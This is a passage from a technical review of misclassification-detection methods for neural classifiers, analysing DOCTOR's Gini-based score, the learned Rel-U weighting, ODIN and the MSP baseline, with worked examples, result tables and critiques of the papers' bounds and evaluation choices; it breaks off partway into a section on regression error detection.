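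The paper's numerical check of this result uses the wrong threshold. On simulated data, Granese and colleagues reject an input only if its error probability is above one half. That threshold matches γ = 1 only for a classifier that is wrong half the time, and theirs was wrong about 18% of the time. They report rates of 6% and 74%, which add up to 80%, more than the theorem's minimum.

### From the optimal detector to the Gini score

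Nobody knows Pe(x), so DOCTOR replaces it with an estimate from the soft prediction p₁, …, p_C, where C is the number of classes. The paper proposes two versions. The first, called D_α, uses

1 − Σₖ pₖ²,

known as the Gini index or Gini impurity. It is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the soft prediction differ. The second version, D_β, uses 1 − maxₖ pₖ, the estimate that the MSP implies. Both versions divide the estimated chance of error by the estimated chance of being right and reject the answer if the ratio exceeds γ.

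Take two soft predictions over three classes, A = (0.6, 0.4, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Both have an MSP of 0.6, so the MSP ranks them equally. Their Gini scores are

- A: 1 − (0.36 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.48
- B: 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56

With γ = 1, D_α rejects B and accepts A, because the ratio is 0.56/0.44 = 1.27 for B and 0.48/0.52 = 0.92 for A. B has the riskier Gini score because its remaining probability is spread over two classes instead of one. The score weights every pair of different classes equally. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) later replaced these weights with learned ones.

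Whether B is riskier depends on how the predicted probabilities differ from the true ones. If they were exact, both answers would have a 40% chance of error, and the Gini score would be wrong to separate them. It could also rank predictions in the wrong order. A third prediction, (0.55, 0.45, 0), has a lower Gini score than B (0.495 against 0.56) but would have a higher chance of error (45% against 40%). The Gini score can beat the MSP only when the probabilities are inexact and the spread among the lower-ranked classes carries information about the inexactness.

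Granese and colleagues justify the Gini score with a pair of bounds. Write G for Σₖ pₖ². Then

(1 − √G) − Δ ≤ Pe(x) ≤ (1 − G) + Δ, with Δ = 2√(2 · KL).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true class probabilities to the soft prediction, Σₖ P(k | x) log(P(k | x)/pₖ). It is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. The first step of the proof bounds the MSP's estimate of the error. G is an average of the pₖ, so it is at most the largest of them, and it is at least the square of the largest. The MSP's estimate therefore lies between 1 − √G and 1 − G. For A, this gives 0.28 ≤ 0.40 ≤ 0.48. The second step shows that the MSP's estimate differs from the true Pe(x) by at most Δ.

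Δ can be so large that the upper bound on the chance of error is useless. Suppose a model with two classes gives its answer a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7. The KL is 0.154 and Δ is 1.11, so the upper bound is 1.29, which rules nothing out. Any KL of 0.125 or more makes the upper bound at least 1. The paper's constant in Δ is four times larger than necessary. With the tighter constant, the upper bound in this example would be 0.46, and the true chance of error is 0.3.

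The paper also argues that Δ should usually be small when the classifier's cross-entropy loss is small. Its formula guarantees that Δ stays below 1 on 90% of inputs only if the average loss is under 0.0125. But each wrong answer has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, because the true class can't have more than half the probability. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time therefore has an average loss of at least about 0.035, which is too high for the guarantee to apply.

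The bounds also do not favour the Gini score over the MSP, so the case for D_α has to come from experiments. The proof uses the MSP's estimate, which is within Δ of the true chance of error, and the bound for the Gini score adds the gap between 1 − G and 1 − maxₖ pₖ.

### Black-box access and the gradient step

DOCTOR works in two settings. In the "totally black box" setting, only the soft prediction is available, as with a commercial service that returns probabilities. In the "partially black box" setting, the detector can also compute gradients with respect to the input, so it can apply temperature scaling and shift the input slightly before scoring it, as ODIN does.

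The paper groups temperature scaling with the second setting, but temperature scaling doesn't need gradients or logits. The log-probabilities equal the logits minus a constant shared by all classes, and subtracting such a constant doesn't change the softmax output. Dividing the log-probabilities by T and applying softmax therefore gives the same result as dividing the logits by T and applying softmax. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) uses the same fact to normalise logits when only the probabilities are available.

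For D_α, the shifted input is

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log[(1 − G) / G]).

The two minus signs cancel, as in ODIN's formula, so every pixel moves in the direction that raises the estimated error ratio, whereas ODIN's step makes the network more confident. At the same temperature, the step for D_β changes each pixel by the same amount as ODIN's, but with the opposite sign.

Appendix C.2 of the paper also describes the aim as increasing the discriminator's value, which is the error ratio, and sets up the optimisation accordingly, so the earlier formula isn't a misprint. The last line of the appendix does contain a sign error, turning a plus into a minus when it rewrites the expression in terms of ODIN's score. By contrast, the ODIN code in the open-source library detectors lowers the loss for the predicted class and so raises its probability.

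By the same reasoning as for ODIN, the step improves the ranking if wrong answers have steeper gradients than correct ones. The appendix does not explain why they should, but the tuning results are consistent with this. Granese and colleagues tried 24 step sizes for ODIN on the task of finding mistakes and chose zero. If a small push towards uncertainty separates wrong answers from correct ones, ODIN's small push towards confidence should make the separation worse.

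### Results on images and text

The experiments use trained classifiers and their standard test sets: DenseNets for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), a ResNet for TinyImageNet, and the language model BERT for product and film reviews. The main measure is the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers rejected when the detector catches 95% of the wrong ones. These are the results on images, in per cent:

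| Data | Accuracy | MSP | D_α | D_α with step | D_β with step | ODIN, retuned | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 18.4 | 34.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 40.7 | 65.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 63 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 43.3 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 63.7 |
| SVHN | 96 | 38.6 | 38.6 | 36.6 | 38.4 | 40.7 | 49.4 |

Without the gradient step, D_α and the MSP perform almost equally well. The difference of 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 amounts to fewer than 30 of about 9,500 correct answers. With the step, D_α does better than the MSP on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10 it wrongly flags about 40 fewer of every 950 correct answers, which raises the precision of the alarms from 22% to 26%.

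The step seems to matter more than the Gini score. Without it, D_β would rank inputs by their temperature-scaled MSP, as the retuned ODIN does with its step size of zero. The two temperatures are close (1.5 and 1.3), so most of the drop from 18.4% to 13.4% on CIFAR-10 must come from shifting the input. D_β does slightly better than D_α on CIFAR-10, even though it doesn't use the Gini score. D_α is ahead by one or two points on the other three datasets, so the Gini score may help a little when combined with the step.

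Granese and colleagues had no validation data, so they compared 264 combinations of temperature and step size on the test sets. For each method, they chose one combination that did well on average. Using a single setting for all four datasets limits overfitting to the test sets but doesn't remove it. The chosen step, 0.00035, is a quarter of the size that usually worked best for ODIN on CIFAR-10.

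The energy score, which Liu and colleagues designed in 2020 to detect OOD inputs, does much worse than the MSP at finding mistakes. So does a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an output lies from each class's average training output, adjusted for how those outputs vary. Without a gradient step, this detector rejected 30.8% of the correct answers on CIFAR-10 and 66.7% on CIFAR-100. A version that also used the network's internal layers had AUROCs of 49.5% and 51.6% on the two datasets, close to chance. It learned to recognize errors from adversarial images, which may not resemble natural mistakes.

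On text, DOCTOR's advantage looks much larger, even without a gradient step:

| Reviews | Accuracy | MSP | D_α | D_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, fashion | 85 | 50.1 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Amazon, software | 73 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| IMDb, films | 90 | 61.7 | 54.2 | 54.4 |

### Gaps that cannot be real

These gaps can't reflect a difference between the detectors. At T = 1 and without a gradient step, D_β rejects an answer when (1 − MSP)/MSP > γ, which is the same as MSP < 1/(1 + γ), so it is the MSP detector with its threshold written differently. Both rank every input in the same order, so they must have the same AUROC and the same false rejection rate. However, their false rejection rates on the fashion reviews are 26.3% and 50.1%.

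The IMDb classifier has only two classes, positive and negative, so D_α can't have a real advantage there either. If the larger probability is p, the Gini score is 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p). This falls steadily as p rises from 0.5 to 1, so it also ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does.

The same problem affects the paper's simulation with two classes. In the harder version, D_α and D_β both have an AUROC of 78%, compared with 70% for the MSP. Granese and colleagues attribute this gap to the MSP discarding useful information, but with two classes it discards none, because the second probability is always one minus the first.

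The way Granese and colleagues chose thresholds, described in Appendix C.3, largely explains why DOCTOR and the MSP can get different figures from the same ranking. They spaced thresholds evenly between the lowest and highest scores instead of using every observed score, which would have given the exact curve. A classifier with high accuracy gives most inputs an MSP very close to 1, so a huge number of predictions can fall between two neighbouring thresholds. Moving from one threshold to the next then rejects them all at once, and the result depends on where the thresholds lie. DOCTOR's thresholds are evenly spaced on the scale of ratios and the MSP's on the scale of probabilities, so they can divide the same ranking at different places.

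The appendix shows how strongly the number of thresholds affects the results for CIFAR-10 without a gradient step:

| Thresholds | AUROC: MSP | D_α | D_β | False rejections: MSP | D_α | D_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.7 | 69.8 | 50.0 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 69.7 |
| 100 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 61.8 | 73.5 | 80.6 | 63.4 |
| 1,000 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 66.5 | 28.9 | 53.1 | 48.3 |
| 10,000 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 68.5 | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 |

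With 10,000 thresholds, the MSP rejects slightly fewer correct answers than D_α (18.0% against 18.4%), but in the main results it rejects slightly more (18.2% against 17.9%). The small advantage of the plain Gini score on CIFAR-10 is therefore within the measurement error. The improvement from the gradient step is more reliable, because the false rejection rates with that step change by at most 0.1 points between 1,000 and 10,000 thresholds.

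D_β's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is still only 68.5% with 10,000 thresholds, while the MSP's is about 94%. A complete curve can't have an AUROC of 68.5% given the other figures in the table. D_β catches 95% of the errors while rejecting 18.6% of the correct answers, so it must catch at least 95% at every higher rejection rate. That part of the curve alone has an area of at least 0.95 × 0.814, or about 77%.

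Some of the curve must be missing from the calculation, and rounding is a possible cause. A computer can round a very high MSP to exactly 1, which makes D_β's ratio 0. If the lowest threshold is also 0, the ratio never exceeds it, so the detector never rejects these predictions and the curve stops early. Rounding would have to affect about a quarter of the correct predictions to produce a gap of 25 points. A temperature of 1.5 would make such rounding rarer, and D_β's AUROC at that temperature, with the gradient step, is a normal 94.8%. Rounding would also explain why Granese and colleagues found D_β so sensitive to the temperature. However, it should affect D_α too, which has no such gap, so the cause remains uncertain.

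Cattelan and Silva also point out that D_β is equivalent to the MSP and D_α to the Gini index.

### The Gini score on ImageNet

Cattelan and Silva also ran a much larger test of the Gini score, on 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They rescaled the AURC so that 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. Without tuning, the Gini score did not improve on the MSP by more than 0.01 for any classifier.

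Their results for two classifiers help explain why. EfficientNet-V2-XL is accurate but bad at ranking its own mistakes, while VGG16 is less accurate but ranks its mistakes well. Lower is better:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Gini score | 0.449 | 0.186 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| MSP, tuned temperature | 0.196 | 0.184 |
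| Gini score, tuned temperature | 0.196 | 0.184 |

Granese and colleagues argue for using the whole soft prediction because the lower-ranked classes carry information that the MSP leaves out. But for EfficientNet-V2-XL, the best untuned score used only the two most likely classes. Cattelan and Silva suggest that such classifiers give too much probability to the least likely classes. A low temperature shrinks those small probabilities. After Cattelan and Silva tuned the temperature on 5,000 labelled images, the Gini score and the MSP performed equally well.

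This makes the Gini score a poor default replacement for the MSP. It doesn't contradict DOCTOR's results with the gradient step, which Cattelan and Silva left out because they studied only scores computed from the logits. The detectors package also leaves out the gradient step unless the user sets one, and uses the Gini score at T = 1.

### Mistakes mixed with OOD inputs

A deployed classifier will meet both ordinary inputs that it gets wrong and OOD inputs for which no answer is right. Granese and colleagues tested this by adding OOD images to the test sets and counting all of them as cases to reject. The OOD images made up a fifth, a third or half of those cases. These are the false rejection rates with photographs of scenes from the iSUN dataset as the OOD images:

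| Training data | OOD share of cases to reject | D_α with step | ODIN, retuned | ODIN, original settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one fifth | 14.0 | 17.2 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | half | 15.1 | 16.1 | 30.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | one fifth | 45.3 | 46.8 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | half | 57.8 | 56.8 | 60.0 |

ODIN's original settings, which include a temperature of 1000, do badly when most of the cases are mistakes. On CIFAR-10 with one fifth OOD, the plain MSP rejects 17.7% of correct answers, and ODIN with these settings rejects more than twice as many. A detector tuned for unfamiliar inputs can thus be worse at catching errors than an untuned one.

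DOCTOR's lead shrinks as the share of OOD samples grows. When half the samples are OOD, the retuned ODIN has a slightly lower false rejection rate on four of the five OOD sets for CIFAR-100. The paper describes DOCTOR as the best choice for mixed data as long as OOD samples do not dominate, which is a fair summary of the CIFAR-10 results but overstates DOCTOR's performance on CIFAR-100.

For pure OOD detection, Granese and colleagues dropped the gradient step and raised D_α's temperature from 1 to 15. With thresholds that caught 95% of the iSUN photographs, D_α wrongly rejected 8.0% of in-distribution CIFAR-10 images, and ODIN with its original settings rejected 6.3%. D_α did better than ODIN on one of the four OOD sets, the cropped LSUN scenes, where it wrongly rejected 5.4% of in-distribution images and ODIN rejected 8.7%.

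Another test used a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images, which look much like the training data, as the OOD inputs. To catch 95% of the OOD images, D_α had to reject 64.2% of the in-distribution images, compared with 76.4% for the energy score and 79.5% for ODIN. Even with D_α, a system that withholds nearly two thirds of its answers to in-distribution images would be of little use.

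## Rel-U: learning which confusions signal an error

The Gini score treats all pairs of classes alike, so a prediction split between "cat" and "dog" scores the same as one split in the same proportions between "cat" and "ship". But classifiers confuse some pairs of classes far more often than others. Piantanida (2024), in *Decoding Misclassification Errors through Model Prediction Diversity*, lists two weaknesses of DOCTOR, which he helped develop: it cannot use labelled validation data, and it performs poorly when there are many classes. Dadalto (listed in some places as Gomes), Romanelli, Piantanida and colleagues addressed the first weakness in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023). Their score, Rel-U, has a separate weight for each pair of classes and learns the weights from examples of the classifier's right and wrong answers.

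### Rao's diversity coefficient

The formula behind Rel-U comes from the study of populations. Rao (1980), in *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients*, defined the diversity of a population as the average difference between two individuals picked from it at random:

H = Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i, j) · pᵢ · pⱼ.

Here pᵢ is the share of type i in the population, and d(i, j) is a nonnegative measure of how much types i and j differ. Rao left the choice of d to the investigator because it depends on the problem. If d is 1 for different types and 0 for identical ones, H is the Gini index.

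Suppose one forest is half oak and half beech, and another is half oak and half pine. Both have a Gini index of 0.5. If an ecologist sets the difference between oak and beech at 0.2 and between oak and pine at 1, Rao's coefficient is 0.1 for the first forest and 0.5 for the second. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold argue that a realistic measure of biodiversity has to reflect the differences between species as well as their abundance. Oksanen (2024), in *Rao Standardization*, writes that Rao's coefficient is perhaps the most common way for ecologists to do this.

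### Weights for pairs of classes

Rel-U applies the same formula to a soft prediction p. With the weights in a matrix D, the score is

s(x) = p D pᵀ = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ · pᵢ · pⱼ,

and the detector flags the answer if s(x) is above a threshold. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) The diagonal of D is zero, so a prediction with all its probability on one class scores zero. If every other entry is 1, the score is the Gini score, which makes DOCTOR's D_α a special case of Rel-U.

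Take the predictions A = (0.6, 0.4, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) again, and let the classes be cat, dog and ship. DOCTOR gives A a score of 0.48 and B a score of 0.56. Now let the weight be 1 for cat–dog and 0.1 for the other two pairs. Each pair occurs twice in the sum, so the scores are

- A: 2 × (0.6 × 0.4 × 1) = 0.48
- B: 2 × (0.6 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.272

Rel-U reverses the order and rates A as riskier because all of A's uncertainty is between the two classes that the classifier tends to confuse.

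Rel-U gives a large weight d to classes that the classifier tends to confuse, which is nearly the opposite of ecology, where d is large for species that are unlike each other. The weights in this example also aren't distances in the usual sense, although Dadalto and colleagues call d a distance, because a detour can be shorter than the direct route. Cat to dog is 1, but cat to ship to dog adds up to 0.2.

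### Deriving the matrix from right and wrong answers

The weights should give wrong answers high scores and correct answers low ones. Dadalto and colleagues therefore minimise

(1 − λ) · (average score of the correct answers) − λ · (average score of the wrong answers),

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The matrix must be symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal and no negative entries. The sum of its squared entries must also stay below a fixed constant, because otherwise multiplying D by ever larger numbers would lower the objective without end.

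This problem has an exact solution. Write m⁻ᵢⱼ for the average of pᵢ · pⱼ over the wrong answers, m⁺ᵢⱼ for the same average over the correct answers, and

aᵢⱼ = λ · m⁻ᵢⱼ − (1 − λ) · m⁺ᵢⱼ.

The score is a weighted sum of the products pᵢ · pⱼ, so the objective equals −Σ dᵢⱼ · aᵢⱼ, and minimising it means making Σ dᵢⱼ · aᵢⱼ as large as possible. A pair with a negative aᵢⱼ can only reduce this sum, so its weight should be zero. For the remaining pairs, the sum is the dot product of two vectors. If the length of one vector is fixed, the dot product is largest when both point in the same direction, so the weights should be proportional to the aᵢⱼ:

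dᵢⱼ = max(0, aᵢⱼ) / Z for i ≠ j.

The constant Z sets the scale and has no effect on the ranking. Here is an invented example with λ = 0.5 that produces the weights used above:

| Pair | Average product, wrong answers | Average product, correct answers | aᵢⱼ | Weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.050 | 1 |
| cat–ship | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| dog–ship | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

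Computing the matrix takes one pass over the validation data and no gradient descent. If every aᵢⱼ is zero or negative, the method uses the Gini score instead.

Rel-U uses the true labels only to sort the classifier's predictions into right and wrong, not to identify the class a misclassified image belonged to. The matrix can still pick up common confusions. In the paper's CIFAR-10 example, the learned matrix gives a high weight to the cat–dog pair. The classifier confused cats and dogs in 56 of its 244 errors on the validation images (23%), although they are only one of 45 pairs of classes. The next most common confusion, between automobiles and trucks, accounted for 16 errors.

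Dadalto and colleagues found that Rel-U works best with λ at 0.5 or above, and that its performance changes little within that range. Because the formula averages within each group, λ = 0.5 balances the correct and wrong answers. They suggest setting λ to the share of correct answers to achieve this balance, but for a classifier that is right 95% of the time, that gives the wrong answers nineteen times the weight of the correct ones, so the matrix depends almost entirely on the wrong ones. In the example above, this would raise the two small weights from 0.1 to 0.14.

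### Confident mistakes

Dadalto and colleagues object to entropy and the Gini score partly because both are very low for an overconfident prediction, even a wrong one. Rel-U largely has the same problem, because its score is at most the largest weight times the Gini score. If the largest weight is 1, a prediction with an MSP of 0.99 scores at most 0.02.

Rel-U can still rank a confident prediction as riskier than a less confident one. With the weights from the example, a prediction of 99% cat and 1% dog scores 0.0198, while one of 90% cat and 10% ship scores 0.018. Yet by the classifier's own probabilities, the first is only a tenth as likely to be wrong. This ranking helps only if the classifier is badly overconfident about cats and dogs.

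Confident mistakes also have little influence on the weights. A wrong answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total for its pair of classes, but one with 0.99 and 0.01 adds 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much. The matrix therefore mainly reflects low-confidence mistakes, which the MSP already tends to flag.

The objective compares average scores, but detection depends on how well the scores rank individual inputs. The score doesn't estimate the probability of error on each input, and it can fall when a prediction is spread over more classes. With the same weights, a prediction of one third for each class scores 0.27, below the 0.48 of prediction A, even though its chance of error would be 67% and A's 40% if the probabilities were exact. With two classes, the matrix has only one free weight, so Rel-U ranks inputs in the same order as the MSP.

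### Results with five training losses

The main experiment uses two networks (DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34), two datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and five training losses, for 20 settings in total. The losses are ordinary cross-entropy and four alternatives. LogitNorm rescales the logits during training to curb overconfidence. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and RegMixUp adds the Mixup loss to cross-entropy. OpenMix adds a class for outliers and blends outlier images into the training data.

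Dadalto and colleagues split each test set into one part for tuning and one for evaluation, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They tuned the temperature and the size of the input step for ODIN, DOCTOR and Rel-U, and also λ for Rel-U. They report the FPR at a TPR of 95%, with correct answers as the positive class. The detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct answers, and the FPR is the share of wrong answers it also accepts. Granese and colleagues instead fixed the share of wrong answers caught, so the figures in the two papers are not comparable.

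For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the FPR was 18.3% for Rel-U, 21.5% for DOCTOR, 24.5% for ODIN and 32.7% for the MSP. This classifier makes about 60 errors in every 1,000 predictions. Each detector rejects 47 of the correct predictions, but Rel-U lets through 11 errors, DOCTOR 13, ODIN 15 and the MSP 20.

The other settings show how much the advantage over DOCTOR varies. Each cell gives the FPR in per cent, for DOCTOR and then for Rel-U:

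| Training loss | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.5 → 18.3 | 41.5 → 41.5 | 14.3 → 14.1 | 34.9 → 32.7 |
| LogitNorm | 37.4 → 37.0 | 68.2 → 68.0 | 31.5 → 31.3 | 65.5 → 65.4 |
| Mixup | 24.5 → 37.6 | 37.7 → 37.7 | 26.8 → 19.0 | 37.5 → 37.5 |
| OpenMix | 33.6 → 31.6 | 48.1 → 45.0 | 28.3 → 28.5 | 41.6 → 39.0 |
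| RegMixUp | 23.3 → 22.0 | 43.3 → 40.0 | 21.8 → 18.2 | 40.9 → 37.7 |

Rel-U has the lowest FPR of the four detectors in 11 settings and ties with DOCTOR for the lowest in three more. Averaged over all 20 settings, the FPR is 46.5% for the MSP, 39.9% for ODIN, 36.1% for DOCTOR and 35.1% for Rel-U. Rel-U leads DOCTOR by one percentage point on average, but by about three points in three of the four RegMixUp and OpenMix settings on CIFAR-100. One bad result for Rel-U, with Mixup on the DenseNet, reduces its average lead.

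With LogitNorm, ODIN does best on all four classifiers, and Rel-U does 4 to 10 points worse. Reduced accuracy is a weak explanation for this gap, although Dadalto and colleagues note that LogitNorm also made the classifiers less accurate. On CIFAR-100, LogitNorm lowered the DenseNet's accuracy by only 0.1 points, yet Rel-U still did 7 points worse than ODIN. OpenMix lowered the same network's accuracy by more, and Rel-U did best in that case.

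The AUROCs hardly differ. On CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, all four detectors reach 93% with the DenseNet and 95% with the ResNet. With the DenseNet, the AURC is 0.78% for the MSP, 0.60% for DOCTOR and 0.59% for Rel-U. With the ResNet, it is 0.35%, 0.34% and 0.30%. Rel-U's advantage is therefore confined to thresholds that accept nearly all correct answers. This is useful because a detector that rejects many correct answers is less practical, but someone who wants to catch 95% of the errors would need a threshold that rejects many more correct answers.

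The standard deviations in the paper are hard to interpret. The MSP has no settings to tune, so with a fixed classifier its results should vary only with the choice of evaluation images. Yet its standard deviation is 13.4 points for one Mixup classifier and 0.0 for all four OpenMix classifiers. Ten random splits are unlikely to give identical results for each of four classifiers, so the reported deviations probably don't all measure the same kind of variation.

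DOCTOR did not outperform ODIN in every later test. In *RAT* (2025), a paper on a training method for misclassification detection, ODIN had an AUROC of 91.3% and DOCTOR 88.7% on a classifier with 97.6% accuracy. On a classifier with 76.2% accuracy, both had an AUROC of 86.4%.

### Whether calibration helps

Dadalto and colleagues also tested whether calibration improves detection. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. They then chose the temperature that calibrated each classifier best and ran both detectors with that temperature, with no input step and with λ = 0.5. The table compares the results with those at a temperature of 1 and with the fully tuned detectors from the main experiment. Each cell gives the FPR for DOCTOR and then for Rel-U:

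| Classifier | ECE before → after | Uncalibrated | Calibrated | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 → 0.01 | 31.1 / 32.7 | 28.2 / 27.7 | 21.5 / 18.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.03 → 0.01 | 44.4 / 45.7 | 45.9 / 46.6 | 41.5 / 41.5 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 → 0.01 | 24.3 / 26.2 | 23.0 / 24.2 | 14.3 / 14.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 0.06 → 0.04 | 40.0 / 40.6 | 38.7 / 38.9 | 34.9 / 32.7 |
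| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.41 → 0.03 | 76.0 / 51.7 | 55.4 / 53.0 | not reported |

On the CIFAR datasets, the classifiers were already well calibrated, and calibration made detection slightly better in three cases and slightly worse in one. On ImageNet, confidence was off by 41 points on average. Calibration lowered DOCTOR's FPR from 76.0% to 55.4%, while Rel-U's rose from 51.7% to 53.0%. Dadalto and colleagues conclude that Rel-U is robust to poor calibration.

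The ImageNet result can also be read less favourably. Before calibration, Rel-U led DOCTOR by 24 points. Tuning only the temperature reduced that lead to 2.4 points, even though Rel-U had learned a matrix with weights for nearly half a million pairs of classes. This fits Cattelan and Silva's suggestion that a tuned temperature helps by shrinking the probabilities of the least likely classes. Rel-U probably has a similar effect. If the small probabilities are about equally common in right and wrong answers, their contributions to aᵢⱼ cancel and the matrix gives them no weight. A user with labelled data could try tuning the temperature first.

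The uncalibrated column shows what the learned matrix achieves without any other tuning. Rel-U does slightly worse than DOCTOR on all four CIFAR classifiers, and its FPR for the DenseNet on CIFAR-10 is 32.7%, the same as the plain MSP's. The drop from 32.7% to 18.3% must therefore come mostly from tuning, unless the two experiments differed in some other way. Dadalto and colleagues varied each setting separately and found that an input step of zero was usually close to the best. Since λ also mattered little, the temperature is the most likely source of the improvement. Choosing the temperature takes labelled data, even if, as they argue, it belongs to the network and shouldn't count as a setting of Rel-U.

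### Ensembles, dropout and a small network

The appendix compares Rel-U with methods that get their information elsewhere, again on classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Monte Carlo dropout ran each network ten times, and the deep ensemble combined five networks. A small neural network learned to predict errors from the classifier's internal features, using the same labelled data as Rel-U. The last competitor uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Dadalto and colleagues turned it into a detector by rejecting an answer if the second most probable label in the set was too likely. These are the FPRs, in per cent:

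| Classifier | Dropout | Ensemble | Small network | Conformal | Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 30.3 | 25.5 | 37.3 | 31.6 | 18.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 47.6 | 45.9 | 78.4 | 46.5 | 41.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 14.8 | 33.6 | 26.8 | 14.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 63.3 | 38.7 | 32.7 |

The small network is the most informative comparison because it had the same labels as Rel-U. It did worst on every classifier, so a rigid formula can beat a flexible model when labelled errors are scarce. The network probably had far too many weights for so few errors, with over 16,000 between its two hidden layers alone, whereas Rel-U's matrix for CIFAR-10 has 45.

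The ensemble came within a point of Rel-U on one classifier. The paper mentions no temperature tuning for the ensemble, which would clearly outperform Rel-U with its default settings on three of the four classifiers and match it on the fourth. The ensemble needs no labelled errors, but it takes five times as much compute.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Labelled errors come from the past, so the weights may not suit the images a classifier meets later. Dadalto and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of artificial damage, at the highest of five levels. On average, the damage lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Rel-U learned its matrix from undamaged images only. The table shows the FPR for DOCTOR and then for Rel-U when the matrix came from a tenth of the test set:

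| Damage | DenseNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 63 → 56 | 78 → 56 |
| Motion blur | 63 → 56 | 59 → 47 |
| Low or high contrast | 77 → 70 | 76 → 68 |
| Gaussian noise | 72 → 73 | 85 → 87 |
| Brightness | 31 → 35 | 30 → 33 |
| Average of all 19 kinds | 67 → 65 | 65 → 60 |

Rel-U had a lower FPR than DOCTOR for 13 kinds of damage with the DenseNet and 14 with the ResNet. The improvement was largest for fog and several kinds of blur, and close to zero for noise. Noise may lead the classifier to confuse different pairs of classes than it does on clean images, so that the learned weights apply to the wrong pairs, but the paper does not test this. Changing the brightness hardly affected accuracy, and Rel-U was no better than DOCTOR on those images, as in the uncalibrated tests on clean images.

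Neither detector would make these classifiers safe to use on badly damaged images. The ResNet is wrong about 40% of the time, and Rel-U accepts 60% of those errors on average, so more than a quarter of the accepted answers would be wrong. This assumes a threshold that still accepts 95% of the correct answers on these images, but a threshold chosen on clean images would behave differently on damaged ones.

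Dadalto and colleagues also used Rel-U to separate CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, after removing 13 CIFAR-100 classes, such as pickup trucks and wolves, that resemble CIFAR-10 classes. They learned the matrix from equal numbers of images from both datasets. Rel-U and DOCTOR had AUROCs within about a percentage point of each other, roughly 91% for the DenseNet and 93% for the ResNet. The experiment requires samples of the unfamiliar images in advance, as ODIN's original tuning did.

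### How many labelled errors it takes

Rel-U needs labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training, and the classifier must get enough of them wrong. Dadalto and colleagues say Rel-U needs hundreds or a few thousand examples, compared with hundreds of thousands for methods that retrain the classifier. They found that it generally improved with more data, especially on CIFAR-100.

Finding a classifier's mistakes takes more labelling when the classifier is more accurate. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set is 1,000 images, and the ResNet gets about 46 of them wrong, roughly one for each of the 45 weights. On CIFAR-100 it gets about 210 of 1,000 images wrong, but there are 4,950 weights to estimate. The shortage is less severe than it looks, because each misclassified image contributes to the weights for all pairs of classes among which the model spreads its probability. Still, a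 sample of that size will miss most rare confusions.

Rel-U also requires labelled examples that could otherwise be used to calibrate the classifier or set the detector's threshold. *RAT* counts it as a method that requires additional training data and gives it half of the validation set. A user who learns the matrix, tunes the temperature and chooses the threshold on the same small sample risks overfitting all three.

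## Estimating how large a regression model's error is likely to be

DOCTOR and Rel-U both need a soft prediction. A regression model outputs only one number, such as the price of a house, which doesn't show whether the model is reliable for that input. Someone also has to choose how large an error must be before the prediction counts as wrong.

Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, begin with a discrepancy function d(y, f(x)), which can be any nonnegative measure of how far the prediction f(x) is from the true value y. They use two, the absolute error |y − f(x)| and the relative error |y − f(x)| / |f(x)|. Given a tolerance ε, a prediction is ε-good if its discrepancy is at most ε and ε-bad if it is larger. The detector flags an input x when

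P(d(Y, f(x)) > ε | x) > γ,

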